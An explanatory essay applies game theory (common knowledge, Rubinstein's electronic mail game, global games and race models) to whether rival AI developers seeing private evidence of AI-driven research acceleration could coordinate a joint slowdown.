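# Ambiguous signs of AI acceleration, common knowledge and coordinated slowdowns

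## Private evidence, public evidence and common knowledge

AI acceleration is a speeding up of AI progress because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the frontier of capability, see the evidence for it first, each in its own laboratory. If AI acceleration went far enough, safety research and regulation might not keep up. One possible response is a slowdown, which is a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development, ranging from a delayed training run to a full pause. But a developer that slows down alone mostly lets its rivals take the lead. So several developers can each see worrying signs and be willing to slow down if the others do, yet all continue at full speed.

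The signs of acceleration are hard to interpret. The most detailed published evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for it. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. The factor of two could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included. Developers decide how to respond to such figures when they schedule training runs and releases. Governments can also order a slowdown, but a government that restrains its own companies cannot be sure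 that others will do the same.

### What each developer knows about the others

A private signal is evidence that one party sees and the others do not. Suppose developer A's records show that its coding agents have halved the time an experiment takes, and developer B has no access to those records. A public signal is evidence that all parties see, and that all know the others see, such as a measurement that an outside body reads out to A and B together. METR's assessment produced both kinds. AP (2026) made the doubling public by reporting it within hours. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which kept that evidence private. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is an understandable reason.

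A higher-order belief is a belief about what others believe, including their beliefs about others' beliefs. A may be sure that acceleration is dangerous and still doubt that B agrees, or doubt that B realises how worried A is. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. The fact becomes common knowledge once one student says it aloud. Similarly, A and B could each find in their own records that AI was doing half their research, and each could assume that the other had not found the same.

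Saying aloud what everybody already knows can change what people do. The encyclopedia includes an old puzzle about diners who cannot see their own faces. Two of them have sauce on their faces. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy ones wipe their faces. Both messy diners already knew that at least one diner was messy, because each can see the other. But when neither wipes at the first ring, each works out that the other must also see a messy face, so their own must be messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

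### Two reasons for not slowing down

The effect of common knowledge depends on what the developers want. In a coordination problem, each developer wants to slow down if enough others do, but not otherwise. It prefers a joint slowdown to a race, and a race to slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off slowing down together than racing. A developer in this position would welcome a slowdown by its rivals and use the time to pull ahead.

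*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001), a book about how public ceremonies help people act together, explains why it matters whether a group faces a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. Parties escape a prisoner's dilemma only if their motives change, for instance because they face penalties or expect to meet the same rivals again. In a coordination problem, each party is already willing to act if enough others do, but needs confidence that they will. Some parties can be more willing than others, so one developer might join a slowdown as soon as a single rival does, and another only when all of them have. Chwe adds that penalties create their own coordination problem, because people are usually willing to enforce them only if others do too.

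### The electronic mail game

Even in a pure coordination problem, parties can share a great deal of knowledge and still fail to act together. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a small model called the electronic mail game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of two friends choosing between restaurants, but its numbers apply equally well to two developers.

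Acceleration is harmless with probability 0.51 and dangerous with probability 0.49, and only A can tell which. Each developer either carries on or slows down. If both carry on when acceleration is harmless, or both slow down when it is dangerous, each gets 2. A developer that slows down alone gets −4. In every other case a developer gets 0. Without communication, their best option is always to carry on, which gives each an average of 1.02. If the facts were common knowledge, each could get 2.

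Now connect them by e-mail. When acceleration is dangerous, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes astray. Say that each message has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. On average about a hundred messages go out before the chain breaks, by which time A knows that B knows that A knows, dozens of layers deep. Neither slows down all the same. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts from the case of no messages at all, goes like this:

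- B has received nothing. Either acceleration is harmless and A sent nothing (probability 0.51), or it is dangerous and the message vanished (0.49 × 0.01, about 0.005). B is 99% sure that it is harmless, in which case A has nothing to gain by slowing down. B carries on.
- A has sent one message and had no confirmation. Either the message vanished (probability 0.01), or it arrived and the confirmation vanished (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). That makes it 50.25% likely that B never got the message and is carrying on. Slowing down would earn A at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1, and carrying on earns 0. A carries on, although A knows that acceleration is dangerous.
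- B has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing since. Either the confirmation vanished, so that A is carrying on for the reason just given, or A's next message vanished. The odds are the same as before, and B carries on.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. A developer that gets no reply to its last message cannot tell whether that message or the reply was lost, and the first is always slightly more likely. With these payoffs, a developer should slow down only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too, and its confidence never reaches one half. A more reliable connection does not help, because even if only one message in a million were lost, the chance that the developer's own message was lost would still be just above one half.

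This is hard to believe as a forecast of what people would do, and Rubinstein himself said that it went against intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two responses. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that when sending or reading messages takes effort, the long chains do not arise or nobody attends to them. Harvey Lederman argues that real people manage to coordinate after a few messages because they do not take one another to be perfectly rational. But Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and also with more than two players who meet publicly in groups but never all together.

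Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, point out that two players end up in the same trap without any messages if each gets a slightly noisy private reading of the situation. Economists model this case as a global game, and it resembles two developers with their own internal measurements much more closely than automatic e-mail does.

Morris and Shin also show that the players fail to coordinate because each decides for itself after seeing how many messages came through, and each would rather the other took the risk of acting alone. If they could commit beforehand to a rule that A slows down whenever acceleration is dangerous and B slows down on receiving the first message, they would slow down together in 99 out of 100 dangerous cases over the same connection.

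### How close to common knowledge is close enough

Developers probably cannot have perfect common knowledge of anything they learn from data. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) developed a substitute called common p-belief, which replaces "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is common p-belief when each party assigns it a probability of at least p, each assigns a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end.

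How high p has to be depends on what each party stands to gain and lose. In Morris and Shin's version, each party gains 1 if a joint action succeeds and loses M if it acts and the joint action fails, so acting makes sense for a party that is at least M/(M+1) sure the other will act. The two developers above lose twice as much by slowing down alone as they gain by slowing down together, so their threshold is the two-thirds already mentioned. If they lost ten times as much as they gained, it would be 10/11, or about 91%. Once the danger is common p-belief at that level, a joint slowdown is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer wants to depart from it on its own.

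The endless confirmations fail because they never create common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Sending fewer messages solves this. Suppose A sends a single message and B's computer sends no reply. A is now 99% sure that B has it, and if it arrives the danger is common 0.99-belief, far above two-thirds. A can expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 from slowing down, and B, on getting the message, can expect 2. Over harmless and dangerous cases together, A averages about 1.97 and B about 1.99, compared with 1.02 before. The confirmations did harm because each one gave its sender a new reason to worry if no reply came. Carrying on together is still an equilibrium, so common p-belief makes a joint slowdown possible but does not guarantee it.

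So counting layers is a poor way to judge how well two parties understand each other. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that A can be nearly sure that B is nearly sure that A is nearly sure of a fact, and so on forever, without the fact being common p-belief for any p above one half. A better test, which Morris credits to Monderer and Samet, is to look for an event with the following property. Whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p both that it has happened and that the fact is true. When such an event happens, all the higher layers follow.

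Common p-belief is enough for coordination when the parties choose among a few actions, but it can fail when they choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine two generals who want to meet on a long street, ideally at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is very occasionally wrong. Each moves his choice of spot slightly towards where the other might be by mistake. These adjustments compound until, however rarely the forecast is wrong, the only stable outcome is to meet at the same spot in all weather. For developers, this suggests that a good public signal could support a choice between carrying on and taking one agreed step, but that a slowdown adjusted continuously to the measured rate of acceleration would be much harder to sustain.

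### Why one announcement differs from many private messages

Chwe's book describes many events that almost become common knowledge. In one example, two co-workers are on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement invites them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. One may hear the friend and see the other look up, but still stay on because she isn't sure the other saw her. If their eyes meet, it becomes common knowledge that both heard the invitation.

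A message can reach many people without any of them knowing that others received it. During the 1996 Republican primary, a firm working for Bob Dole made more than ten thousand telephone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. Dole's campaign defended the calls by saying they carried the same messages as its television commercials. Chwe replies that people watching a commercial know that others are watching it, while a voter who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had.

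Governments have taken advantage of this. Egypt's attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977 set off major riots, and later governments quietly made the loaves smaller. Each buyer could notice that a loaf had shrunk without knowing how many others had noticed. AI acceleration that shows up a few per cent at a time in each developer's own records is similar, because each developer can notice it without knowing how many others have.

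Who talks to whom also matters. In a model by Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of four people will act if at least three of them do, counting themselves. Suppose A, B, C and D form a ring in which each talks only to the two neighbours. A knows that B and D are willing, which makes three, but knows nothing about C. If C were unwilling, B would not act, because B never talks to D. A cannot rule this out. All four reason this way, so nobody acts. If A, B and C instead all talk to one another and D talks only to C, there are still four conversations, but A, B and C act. For developers, a meeting of three company heads could achieve more than a ring of private calls.

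Experimental subjects also respond to the difference. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a possibly higher one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both, or when each heard separately. This gives Chwe some support, though two people splitting a small profit are very different from rival companies.

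Chwe notes that common knowledge requires each party to know not only that the others have received a message but also how they understand it. The METR figures met this second condition less well. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its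 models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had passed an early warning threshold by then. A rival developer can be confident that everyone in the industry has seen the factor of two, but it has much less reason to think that the others regard it as grounds for slowing down.

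## Finding out whether developers face a coordination problem at all

If developers face a coordination problem, it could be enough to start a joint slowdown that each of them knows all the others take the measured doubling as a sign of danger. That knowledge would not be enough if they face a prisoner's dilemma, so it is worth checking which problem they face before anyone builds a shared signal.

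### How rising danger changes the choice

Take two developers, A and B, and suppose that a disaster would leave both with nothing. Without a disaster, each one's business is worth 100 if both continue at full speed and 90 if both slow down. If only one continues, its business is worth 140 and its rival's 40. The chance of disaster is 5% if both slow down, 30% if one continues and 40% if both do. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding disaster gives these payoffs, with A's first:

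| Lower danger | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 85.5, 85.5 | 28, 98 |
| A continues | 98, 28 | 60, 60 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. If B slows down, A gets 98 by continuing instead of 85.5 by slowing down, and if B continues, A gets 60 instead of 28. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both continue and get 60, although both would prefer the 85.5 they would each get if both slowed down.

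Now let AI acceleration make it more dangerous to continue, so that the chance of disaster rises to 50% if one developer continues and 60% if both do:

| Higher danger | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 85.5, 85.5 | 20, 70 |
| A continues | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B slows down, A now gets 85.5 from slowing down and only 70 from continuing. If B continues, A still gets more from continuing (40) than from slowing down (20). Each developer does better by matching the other, which makes this a coordination problem, and A should slow down once it is about 56% sure that B will. With these numbers, the situation becomes a coordination problem when the chance of disaster from one developer continuing alone passes 39%.

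How likely a disaster must be to make a joint pause stable depends on how bad it would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. A joint pause becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a disaster would be. The threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age may put a very high value on winning quickly.

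Whether developers face a coordination problem also depends on how much of a lead one gains by accelerating alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. A country that takes care while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added risk. Compared with both taking care, accelerating alone is therefore worth (0.5 − x) times the difference between first and second prize, minus c. If the prizes are worth 100 and 20 and x is 0.3, the gain before subtracting c is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and a coordination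 problem if it is above 16.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn income from ordinary AI in the meantime. A careful pace can then hold even if c is below 16, as long as the countries earn enough by staying careful together and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. AI acceleration may therefore help a slowdown by raising c, but it also brings AGI closer, which leaves the countries less future income to lose by breaking an agreement.

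### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger does not stop a race that has already begun. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and a disaster hits both of them whoever causes it. The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player deploys first or comes second, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and second place is worth nothing. A player deploys once the AGI is worth more than 10/0.5 = 20, whether the loss from a disaster would be 100 or 10,000. But if the loss would be 100, deploying brings an expected net gain only when the AGI is worth more than (10 + 0.5 × 100)/0.5 = 120. Between 20 and 120, the players race even though the one that deploys expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region,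 and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The problem gets worse still if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer. With the same figures, a player that gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance would be willing to deploy an AGI worth nothing, just to keep the rival from deploying first.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that companies race once the market has enough of them, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether it took part or not, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

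Tan's comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the player does not. In the payoff tables, this is the column where B continues, and A does best there by continuing at both levels of danger. So Tan is right that fear alone won't stop a developer that expects its rivals to continue. But that is also true in a coordination problem, and it doesn't show that developers would abandon a joint slowdown if they started one.

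### When one side is ahead

The simplest case has roughly equal rivals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state leads. Each state chooses once between pausing and racing to superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. Winning safely is worth 1, losing the race is worth 0 in the harshest version, and the key number is C, the harm from losing control.

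According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence both race if C is below about 1.6. They face a coordination problem if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Now suppose one state, the leader, has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. A shared signal would not help, since the laggard in this model already knows how dangerous racing is.

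Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence is indirect at best, because none of it measures how a government weighs losing control against winning. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

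### When developers can watch and respond

Developers can also change their pace as they learn what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can each move at any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both developers' models are at or below the threshold. When either developer goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk usually grows, and never falls, as the distance above the threshold increases. Until a disaster happens, each developer's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's.

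A developer with the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two developers who are level with each other move along the threshold at speed g. If they are somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up, and if they are far above it, they race instead. A developer that has fallen behind catches up at full speed, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

Because the risk can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant risk per year that would make endless racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the changing risk. Developers' profits grow at a rate of α − β a year when both race and g(α − β) when both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to yearly growth but exposes developers to the hazard. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when the effective hazard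 is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the effective hazard must be at least 0.05 a year.

Joint pacing can be better than joint racing without being an equilibrium. At the lower danger in the payoff tables, pacing together beats racing together by 85.5 to 60, but each developer still has a reason to break away. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can keep pacing together because each sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond by racing. A developer that breaks away gets no useful lead and ends up in the race it could have had anyway. So with instant detection, pacing becomes an equilibrium exactly where it stops being worse than racing.

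Even then, racing can remain an equilibrium. A developer that slows down against a rival who will always race gives up its own growth, α, and gets no relief in return, so it keeps racing until the hazard passes (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this upper limit is 0.15 a year:

| Effective hazard per year | What is stable | What a shared signal could do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Very little, because both developers prefer racing |
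| 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing | Help them move from racing to pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not endless racing | Less, because racing is already unstable |

When the hazard is below 0.05, the developers would rather race together than pace together, which game theorists call a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also form a deadlock before the risk of disaster is counted. Two players who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 each if they escape disaster, while two who always play safe expect 59 each, so playing safe becomes better for both only when the risk exceeds about 13%. Fudenberg and Koh's developers count only their own lost profits, so at a hazard of 0.04 they would race however much everyone else stood to lose.

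Slow detection brings the prisoner's dilemma back. A developer's internal models may be well ahead of those it has released, and during the detection lag, the time before rivals learn of a change, it can build a lead that they cannot easily undo. With the same numbers, a discount rate of 20% a year and a constant hazard of 0.06 above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows joint pacing only if the lag is under about eight months. At a hazard of 0.10 the limit is about four years. They suggest that an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models, such as METR, could shorten the lag. (In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study delayed monitoring when a developer that stops cannot restart.)

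The model's main weakness here is its assumption that both developers always know where the safety threshold is and how the risk grows above it. Real developers disagree about how much AI is speeding up their research, so one might estimate the effective hazard at 0.03 and its rival at 0.12. They would then disagree about which row of the table applied to them.

### How much of the risk comes from the prize

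Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. The paper follows three developers from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stood to gain.

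In the main calibration, racing developers use 50% of their computing power for this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three together, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for the later payoff. Developers acting separately each bear only a third of the hazard that their own speed adds, so the required reduction triples to 0.75%. The contest for the prize raises it by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%.

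The prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If developers first had to take into account all the hazard they cause, the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. But if racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the harm that developers impose on one another explains more of the gap than the prize does.

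These figures describe a scenario, and Gan did not estimate them from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to spend 50%, and the contest's large role is partly a result of that assumption.

Much of Gan's disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh depends on whether developers can respond to one another. In Gan's model, each developer picks one research share and keeps it, so none can respond to a broken promise by speeding up. Each would gain by breaking a pledge to go slowly, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint by one developer still has some value. If one developer alone keeps to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this fall is about 27% of the one the rule would produce if it bound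 everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment by one company leads its competitors to slow down.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September 2026, will not slow the race, because it leaves developers free to choose their speed. Its audits could still reduce the risk by getting developers to do more safety work. But even if every developer raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, they would race harder in response, and the risk would be 53.6%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

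### Could a few leaders simply agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all warn about AI while racing to build it. Grace asks what would stop them if they talked and decided they wanted to pause together. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she finds it hard to believe that they couldn't win over the other people they need or work out how to check compliance. She grants that they would need China's leader, but asks what exactly makes him impossible to approach.

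This is a good challenge to anyone who treats the race as inevitable. With so few people involved, one meeting could create most of the common knowledge needed to solve a coordination problem. But Grace assumes that the leaders have already decided they want a mutual pause. At the lower danger level in the payoff tables, each leader could sincerely prefer a joint slowdown to a race and still have a reason to keep racing after the meeting. The lack of a pause when she wrote in April 2026 could mean that the leaders had not tried very hard, as she believes, or that at least one of them would have used a pause to get ahead.

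### Questions that separate the two cases

Nobody can read a developer's real payoffs off a table. Someone deciding whether a shared signal would help can put these questions to each developer, and compare the answers with what it does:

- Would it slow down if every rival verifiably did? Yes suggests a coordination problem and no suggests a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. Public support for a common rule does not settle the matter, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint slowdown to a race. Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point about companies that call for regulation. A better sign is a pledge that names its conditions in advance and lets inspectors see work that rivals cannot.
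- Would it slow down even if no rival did? If so, it does not need a signal about the others.
- How much would the danger fall if it alone held back? If it expects a rival to reach the same point a month later, the answer may be hardly at all, and then Tan's argument applies.
- How far ahead could it get before anyone noticed, and how much would that lead be worth? In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and a smaller prize makes a coordination problem more likely.
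- Does it believe that its own AI would be safer than its rivals'? If several developers do, more alarming evidence could make each of them keener to get there first.
- Would the developer furthest behind give the same answers as the leader? A slowdown that suits the leader may be the laggard's best chance to overtake.

If a developer too important for the others to ignore would keep going while they slowed down, better evidence of danger will help only if it changes that developer's mind. Otherwise its incentives have to change, for instance through a binding limit on speed. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the harm and having the winner of the race share the prize.

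## Calculating when developers with private evidence slow down together

Developers who face a coordination problem may still race, because slowing down together and racing together can both be stable outcomes. In the payoff tables for developers A and B, a joint slowdown becomes stable once the chance of disaster from one developer continuing alone reaches 39%. If the chance is always ten percentage points higher when both continue, as in both tables, racing together also stays stable until the chance from one developer continuing alone reaches 83%. Between 39% and 83%, A and B could end up in either outcome even if the danger were common knowledge.

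If developers' evidence is private and slightly inaccurate, as in a global game, theory gives a more precise prediction. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that with two players, only the risk-dominant outcome remains as the private errors shrink. For two players in the same position, this is the outcome in which each takes the action that would be better for them if the other were equally likely to take either action.

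In the higher-danger table, if B were equally likely to slow down or continue, A would average (85.5 + 20)/2 = 52.75 by slowing down and (70 + 40)/2 = 55 by continuing. So both continue, although they would do better by slowing down together. Slowing down is the better choice only if the chance of disaster from one developer continuing alone exceeds about 52%. Between 39% and 52%, a joint slowdown would be stable under common knowledge, but A and B will not reach it with only private evidence.

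### A model with many developers

In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin apply the same argument to a crowd of speculators. Each decides whether to sell a currency, and the central bank gives up defending the exchange rate if enough of them sell. Fewer sellers are needed when the economy is weaker. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses a simple version that fits developers if we replace the devaluation with a joint slowdown.

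Suppose there are many developers of equal size, and θ measures how dangerous AI acceleration is. A slowdown holds if at least a share 1 − θ of them slow down, which is 60% at θ = 0.4 and 10% at θ = 0.9. Fewer are needed when the danger is greater, perhaps because governments and customers would put pressure on the rest. A developer that slows down loses c whatever happens, and gains 1 if the slowdown holds. A developer that carries on always gets 0. A developer should therefore slow down if it thinks the probability that the slowdown will hold is at least c, so if c is 0.7, it has to be at least 70% sure.

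At extreme values of θ, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. If θ is 1 or more, the slowdown holds even if nobody else joins, so slowing down is best. If θ is below 0, the slowdown fails even if everyone joins, so carrying on is best. If θ is in between and everyone knows its value, there are two stable outcomes: everyone slows down, or everyone carries on.

Each developer now sees only its own reading of θ, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.05. Before seeing its reading, a developer considers every level of danger equally likely (a flat prior). We can then work out what developers do at very low and very high readings, and use those results to work out what they do at readings closer to the middle.

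We start with the upper one. A developer with a reading of 1.026 is 70% sure that θ is at least 1, so it slows down regardless of what it expects the others to do. The others can work this out. If θ is 0.95, about 6% of developers will get a reading that high because of error, and the slowdown needs only 5%, so it is certain to hold at 0.95 as well. Any developer that is 70% sure that θ is at least 0.95 will now slow down too, which makes the slowdown certain at 0.91, and so on.

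The same reasoning applies starting from low readings. A developer with a reading under 0.026 is less than 70% sure that θ is above 0, so it carries on regardless of what it expects the others to do. At θ = 0.09, about 10% of developers get readings that low. The slowdown needs 91% of developers but at most 90% can join, so it is certain to fail. The next step extends the region where the slowdown must fail to about 0.17. The two regions keep growing until they meet at 0.7.

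### Deriving the cut-off

Two conditions are enough to find the meeting point without going through all the steps. Let θ\* be the critical danger and x\* the reading above which a developer slows down.

- When the danger is exactly θ\*, the share of developers with readings above x\* must be exactly 1 − θ\*, just enough for the slowdown to hold.
- A developer whose reading is exactly x\* must be indifferent, so it must be exactly c sure that the danger is at least θ\*.

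With a flat prior and symmetric errors, the chance that the danger is above θ\* given a reading of x\* equals the chance of a reading below x\* given a danger of θ\*. Both equal c by the second condition. So when the danger is θ\*, a share c of developers carry on and the remaining 1 − c slow down. The first condition then gives 1 − c = 1 − θ\*, so θ\* = c.

If c is 0.7, a joint slowdown is possible under common knowledge at any danger above 0, but with private errors it happens only above 0.7. Each developer's own cut-off x\* is slightly higher, at 0.726, because it wants to be 70% sure that the danger is past the critical level. This table shows what happens near the cut-off:

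| Danger θ | Share that must slow down | Share that does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | under 1% |
| 0.65 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 68% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 93% |

At a danger of 0.65, almost every developer has a reading above 0.5, and each would get 0.3 instead of 0 from a joint slowdown, yet only 6% slow down. A small increase in danger, from 0.65 to 0.75, completely changes the outcome. More accurate private readings would make this change more abrupt, but it would still happen around 0.7. A lower cost c would make it happen at a lower danger, since the cut-off equals c.

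### Why every share looks equally likely at the cut-off

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the result by what a developer can infer about how its reading ranks among the others. With a flat prior, the developer can't tell from its reading whether that reading is unusually high or low. If its error is larger than those of 90% of the others, for example, then 10% of them have higher readings. But its error is equally likely to rank anywhere, so the share of others with higher readings is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

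Developers with readings above the cut-off slow down, so a developer exactly at the cut-off considers every share of others slowing down equally likely. The chance that this share is at least 1 − θ is therefore θ, and the developer is indifferent between slowing down and continuing when θ = c.

Only a developer at the cut-off has this belief. One with a reading of 0.85 would expect about 96% of the others to slow down. But Morris and Shin show that developers away from the cut-off also choose correctly if they estimate the danger, suppose that the share of others who slow down is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and take the action with the best average result. A developer could do this without working out what the others believe about one another's beliefs.

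The rule also shows why the outcome is so cautious. Developers at the cut-off have good information about the danger but almost none about whether they are more or less worried than the other developers.

### Adding a public signal

A public signal gives developers some idea of what the others' readings are likely to be. Suppose everyone sees a public reading y of the danger, with precision α, in addition to a private reading with precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a precision of 100. The two conditions for the cut-off now combine into one equation:

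Φ⁻¹(θ\*) − (α/√β)(θ\* − y) = √(1 + α/β) × Φ⁻¹(c)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If α is 0, the equation again reduces to θ\* = c.

There is a single cut-off if the left-hand side always rises with θ\*. Its first term rises at a rate of at least √(2π), or about 2.5, and the second falls at a rate of α/√β. The condition for a single outcome, whatever the public reading turns out to be, is therefore

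α/√β ≤ √(2π)

or public precision divided by the square root of private precision. The constant depends on the payoffs. In another game that Morris and Shin study, in which the gain rises steadily with the share that joins, it is about 3.5 when private readings are much more accurate than the public one.

If private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the condition holds as long as the public error's standard deviation is at least 0.2. When the latter is 0.25 and c is 0.7, there is still only one cut-off, but it drops from 0.92 after a reassuring public reading of 0.4 to 0.42 after an alarming one of 0.9.

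If the public error is instead 0.1, the same as the private error, α/√β is 10 and the condition fails. After a public reading of 0.6, the equation has one solution very close to 0, another very close to 1, and an unstable third at about 0.53. Everyone knows that nearly all private readings are around 0.6. If developers expect one another to slow down at such readings, each is almost certain that the slowdown will hold and joins it, but if they expect one another to carry on, each is almost certain that it will fail and carries on. With accurate public evidence, developers can therefore slow down together at levels of danger where they would have carried on with private evidence alone, but they can also carry on at levels where they would have slowed down.

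When private evidence is more precise, public evidence can also be more precise without allowing more than one outcome. If private errors shrink from 0.1 to 0.025, the outcome is still unique with a public error as small as 0.1.

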